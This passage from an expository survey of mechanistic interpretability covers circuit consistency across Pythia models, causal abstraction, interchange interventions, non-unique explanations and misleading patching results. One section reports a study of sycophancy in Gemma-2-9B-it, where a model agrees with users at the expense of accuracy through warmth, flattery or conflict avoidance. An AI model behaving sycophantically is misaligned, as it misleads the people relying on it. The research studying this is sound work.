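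The title *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is still somewhat stronger than the evidence. Connections worked 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points better on the band where ACDC found them. This advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but zero ablation also reduced accuracy in the three larger models almost to zero, which left little to compare. In the same four models, pairs of circuits agreed (both right or both wrong) on only 78% to 93% of examples, so the circuits were not exact substitutes. Word frequency doesn't seem to explain the disagreements, because circuits from different bands agreed slightly more often than circuits from the same band.

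Word frequency did affect how early in their layers the models reached an answer. Their predictions settled about 78% to 90% of the way through the layers for rarer words and 61% to 72% for common ones. The tests also did not cover specialisation at particular word positions or in features inside a component.

That last limit helps to reconcile this study with the clusters that Franco and colleagues found. Changing word frequency leaves a prompt's structure unchanged, but the prompts Franco and colleagues used differed in structure, which could require a different way of finding the name. They also compared the signals that heads received, which a list of connections leaves out. But as Makou and colleagues point out, Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one cluster works on prompts from another. Swapping the signals between clusters would test more directly whether the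 mechanisms differ.

What counts as the circuit also depends on how many searches must select a connection. In the largest Pythia model, keeping only the connections selected in all five conditions retained 14% of the circuit's accuracy. Keeping those selected in at least three retained nearly all of the accuracy in every model above the smallest. When several routes can do the same job, requiring all conditions to agree discards connections that are important but interchangeable. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave the same result, with transfer efficiencies between 94% and 99%.

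Pooling different models can also create a spurious pattern. Across all five Pythia models, the share of connections common to every condition had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the relative size of the circuit, but the average correlation within a single model was 0.01.

### Three kinds of sycophancy

Sycophancy, in which a language model agrees with a user at the expense of accuracy, is a harder case because nobody knows in advance whether it has one mechanism or several. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, proposed that similar agreement can come from warmth, from seeking approval through flattery, or from avoiding conflict. They tested Gemma-2-9B-it on 948 situations involving social pressure, presenting each one with a neutral prompt and with a persona prompt for each of the three proposed causes.

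The replies were similar, but an AI judge could partly tell them apart, sorting them into five categories with 57.8% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. It identified flattery 72% of the time and conflict avoidance only 18.7% of the time. Inside the model, linear probes separated the categories perfectly from layer 14 onward.

Each mode had its own persona prompt, so the probes could have separated the modes perfectly by detecting traces of the instructions. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the test without personas, using situations designed to produce each mode, and the probes still reached 96.7%. The persona prompts therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the situations differed between modes, and the researchers acknowledge that the probes may be detecting regularities in the text.

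The interventions gave weaker support for separate mechanisms. Adding the main directions for a mode to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for flattery, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing those directions from a run already in that mode had less than 7% of the effect of erasing the whole layer. The directions can thus produce much of the behaviour without being necessary for it. Self-repair and information about the mode that remains in other directions could both contribute to this.

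The modes were easiest to tell apart at layer 18, but removing a mode's directions there had very little effect. The same ablation did about 80 times as much damage at layer 22 for warmth and at layer 26 for conflict avoidance, though the damage was still small.

The detailed results do not fit well with the abstract's description of "distinct attention circuitry". Of the 96 heads tested, 26 had a larger effect on warmth than on the other modes, and none was selective for flattery or conflict avoidance. Ablating the most important warmth heads together produced less than 5% of the layer's causal effect. In the body of the paper, Jain and colleagues conclude that the modes mostly share the same heads.

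They also found that the model's neutral state was closest to conflict avoidance in 85% of cases, although its neutral replies most often resembled flattery. They infer that the model is conflict-avoidant internally and only sounds flattering. Similarity between activations cannot establish this, for the same reason that detecting information with a probe cannot establish that the network uses it. A stronger test would be to intervene on the activations to change one mode into another, which they plan to try, or to check whether a circuit found for one mode also works for the others.

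## From measured effects to an explanation of the network

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and ablations show that units 4 and 9 have large effects on its answer. These effects do not show whether the network adds the first two numbers and then the third. Kadu and colleagues showed that patching one component at a time can miss interactions, so the separate effects may not predict the effect of changing both units. To explain the network, a researcher has to propose an algorithm and test whether parts of the network behave like its steps. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that some researchers would reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for explanations that trace a complete causal pathway from input to output, which most early work does not do.

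### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully simplifies a complicated one. Here the simple model is an algorithm that computes S = x + y and then S + z. A researcher matches S to some part of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines a full matching as assigning each unit either to one of the algorithm's variables or to an unused group, and specifying which activations count as each value of a variable. For example, any activation between 7.5 and 8.5 might count as S = 8.

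An interchange intervention tests the match by making the same swap in the algorithm and in the network. Let the base input be 1, 2 and 3, with the answer 6, and let a second input, the source, be 2, 6 and 9, with the answer 17. In the algorithm, S is 3 on the base and 8 on the source, so running the base with the source's S gives 8 + 3 = 11. In the network, the researcher patches the matched part with its activation from the source. Other hypotheses about what that part holds predict other answers:

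| What the patched part holds | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| x + y | 11 |
| x + z | 13 |
| y + z | 16 |
| the final answer | 17 |
| nothing that the network uses | 6 |

A single pair of inputs may not distinguish the hypotheses. If the source were 4, 5 and 6, the first three would all predict 12. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

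A variable may also be spread over several units. Suppose one unit holds u = x + y + z, another holds v = x + y − z, and the output is u. Neither unit alone holds x + y, but (u + v)/2 equals x + y and (u − v)/2 equals z. Replacing the base's value of (u + v)/2 with the source's, while keeping the base's (u − v)/2, gives u = 8 + 3 = 11, as the algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search (DAS) can find such combinations by training a rotation of the activations.

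### One network, many explanations

A perfect score may not single out one algorithm. Suppose a network stores x, y and z in three separate units and adds them in one step. One input has x = 1 and z = 3, and a second has x = 2, y = 6 and z = 9. Replacing the first two units' values with those from the second input gives 2 + 6 + 3 = 11, which matches an algorithm that computes x + y first. Replacing the last two instead gives 1 + 6 + 9 = 16, which matches an algorithm that computes y + z first. Both algorithms pass on every pair of inputs, although the network never computes either sum separately.

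Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They searched in two ways:

- Starting from circuits, they found 85 parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had an average of about 536 consistent readings of its units as logic gates, or 45,543 readings in all.
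- Starting from algorithms, they tested two of the 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement. They found 159 ways of matching these two formulas to the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including matches for both.

As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

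These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit, which counts separately. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so it is an easy test to pass. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as they added functions, up to four. But two different algorithms can still match one network perfectly, however one counts circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation did not resolve the problem either, and it is hard to justify rejecting a quite different algorithm for using one more unit.

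Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network might accept any explanation that lets them do it. In the three-unit example, both algorithms correctly predict the results of the swaps they describe, but it would be a mistake to claim that the network computes one of the sums first.

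### Matching that is too flexible

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map between activations and the variables of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. They assumed, among other things, that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and can lead to any possible output. A sufficiently complicated map can then act like a lookup table. For each combination of base and source, it produces an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires.

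The problem also arises with maps that researchers can train in practice. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested an algorithm that tracks the order of the names in the indirect object task. Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, rotations matched the algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested where the network kept the relevant variables. This difference between layers disappeared with nonlinear maps. However, accuracy stayed near 50% for an algorithm that merely copies the first input, apparently because the trained maps were not powerful enough.

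One response is to allow only linear maps, which include rotations. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) link what a network implements to which interventions may count as evidence. They knew of no case in which a pretrained language model represents a causal variable nonlinearly, although some linear features in these models need more than one dimension. If none is found, the restriction excludes little. But most searches have used linear methods, which would not find a nonlinear variable, and small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use nonlinear representations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

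### Dormant pathways

Linear maps can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studies patches that change an activation along only one direction. Its simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input to its output. Units 1 and 3 hold the input, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is 2 × unit 2 + unit 3, so unit 1 has no influence on it. The table shows the result of patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

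| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, unit 3 patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the sum of units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch raises the sum of units 1 and 2 from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each. Unit 1 determines the size of the change but has no effect on the output. The effect comes from unit 2, which is dormant on every real input. The output is the same as if the patch had replaced the stored input, but unit 3, which normally carries the input, has not changed.

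Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names, first in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant, and then in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

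| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction from DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and replacing the whole layer had almost no effect. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. Dormant pathways may also explain why a method for editing facts in language models works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

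Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that in the three-unit network, unit 3, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the true carrier, also fails the test of removing the disconnected part. Lowering unit 2 by 0.4 while raising unit 3 by 0.8 leaves the output unchanged, so part of unit 3's direction counts as disconnected. Without that part, the patch raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the original effect remains. They also note that patching the MLP direction changed at most 4.2% of the model's answers, which they consider a failure to find anything.

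Makelov and colleagues had defended measuring the change in preference because several components usually share a signal, so three components with effects of this size could together reverse an answer. They had also conceded that the roles of the units in their small example are partly arbitrary, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges those roles. The reply shows that removing the disconnected part can raise a false alarm. It is less convincing about GPT-2, where replacing the whole MLP layer had no effect, whereas replacing the whole hidden layer in the three-unit network changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should if the layer carries the input.

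### Linking unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general form of the problem, which requires one direction that separates the inputs into two groups and another that changes the output. Neither direction has to be dormant. A linear map can link them so that a difference along the first produces a change along the second, even if the network never connects the two.

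To demonstrate this, they chose a hypothesis that no competent language model should satisfy: that the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. They trained a map on Pythia-1B that was slightly more flexible than a rotation. Swapping the supposed gender variable then shifted the model's predictions between singular and plural verbs, as the false hypothesis required. Because the model normally uses the output direction, the patched state may look quite natural, so a check for unnatural states might miss it.

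A second example involves a hypothesis researchers had taken seriously, that a model adding two-digit numbers stores whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so swapping the carry from the second sum into the first should give 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but a search using the more flexible map found two dimensions in which the swap worked. Ablating them lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model barely depends on them. The researchers could also use the direction that separates sums with and without a carry to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a carry would not do. Llama may still represent the carry in some other, perhaps nonlinear, way.

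### Matching the claim to the evidence

The swap that turns 91 into 81 is real evidence that a researcher can control the model's answer. It is not evidence that the model carries a one in those dimensions. Joshi and colleagues analyse several such gaps between what an experiment establishes and what researchers often conclude from it:

| Evidence | What it supports | What needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
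| A sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations well | It gives one sparse description of them | Its features are the model's own concepts |
| Ablating a circuit changes a behaviour | The circuit affects the behaviour on the tested prompts | No other circuit produces it |
| Patching a component changes the output | The change is enough to alter the output | The behaviour depends on that component |
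| Adding a direction makes refusals more common | The direction can control refusal | The model itself uses that direction to decide |
| A changed activation would have stopped one harmful answer | The change works on that prompt | It works on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues recommend stating exactly which quantity a study estimates, which interventions it used and which explanations fit the results equally well. They compare this to telling apart two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which can be done with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them. Similarly, an experiment on a network narrows the possible explanations to a group that its interventions cannot distinguish.

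This is also their answer to the view that an explanation only has to be useful. Two explanations may work equally well on the tested prompts but make different predictions elsewhere. For instance, edits to a model's stored facts sometimes fail when someone rephrases the question. The argument is strong when people will rely on the explanation in new situations, and weaker when the tests already cover the intended use.

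### Testing every step

Interchange interventions usually compare only final outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose axioms that also compare the steps in between. A researcher must supply one function that reads the algorithm's symbols from the activations, much as a probe does, and another that turns symbols back into activations. Four conditions must then hold on all but a small share ε of inputs:

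1. After every step, the symbols read from the network agree with those the algorithm has computed from the original input.
2. Each step of the algorithm also gives the right symbols when it starts from symbols read from the network.
3. The network gives the same output if the algorithm replaces all its steps up to any point.
4. The output also stays the same if the algorithm replaces any single step.

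The conditions on whole sequences matter because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, the complete algorithm could be wrong on as many as 20%. To check the axioms, a researcher only has to count violations on test inputs. Three violations in 1,000 give an estimate of 0.3% for ε, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06% to 0.9%.

Replacing a step is a demanding test because the rebuilt activation contains only what the algorithm's symbols specify, so an algorithm that leaves out something the network needs will fail. Palumbo and colleagues report that the axioms held for a known account of a small transformer that does modular addition. The axioms also held for a new account of another small transformer, which tries the possible truth values to decide whether a logical formula with five variables can be true. But the axioms do not guarantee a unique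 explanation. In the network that stores x, y and z separately, for example, both orders of addition satisfy all four axioms. Palumbo and colleagues also say the axioms may not always be sufficient.

### Checks that narrow the choice

Restricting the map removes many false matches. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer nonlinear map matched the name-order algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned the task. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's accuracy much more closely but sometimes exceeded it, so even these maps may have learned part of the task themselves. Rotations are more restrictive than general linear maps, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that they can also link unrelated directions, under stricter conditions.

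Testing on new inputs exposes maps that have memorised their training examples. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map's accuracy was low. The same check did not expose the dormant pathway in GPT-2, because such a pathway can generalise as well as the one the network normally uses. The direction Makelov and colleagues tested still worked with new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

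Random controls show how easily a method succeeds when there is nothing to find. A high score on a trained network is weak evidence if the same search scores as well on an untrained one. Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers and found a more effective direction than the original, which is good evidence that the original did not depend on anything the layer had learned. Testing a deliberately false hypothesis, such as the one about gender and verbs, serves the same purpose without changing the network.

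Ablation can then test whether the network needs what the search found. Removing the pair of dimensions that the map had selected for the supposed carry variable left accuracy at 98.8%. Removing random pairs left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The difference is small, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that self-repair could hide a larger one. They suggest also comparing the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that changes the output. The two could line up for subject number in ordinary verb agreement, a variable that the model really uses, but they were at right angles in the two spurious cases.
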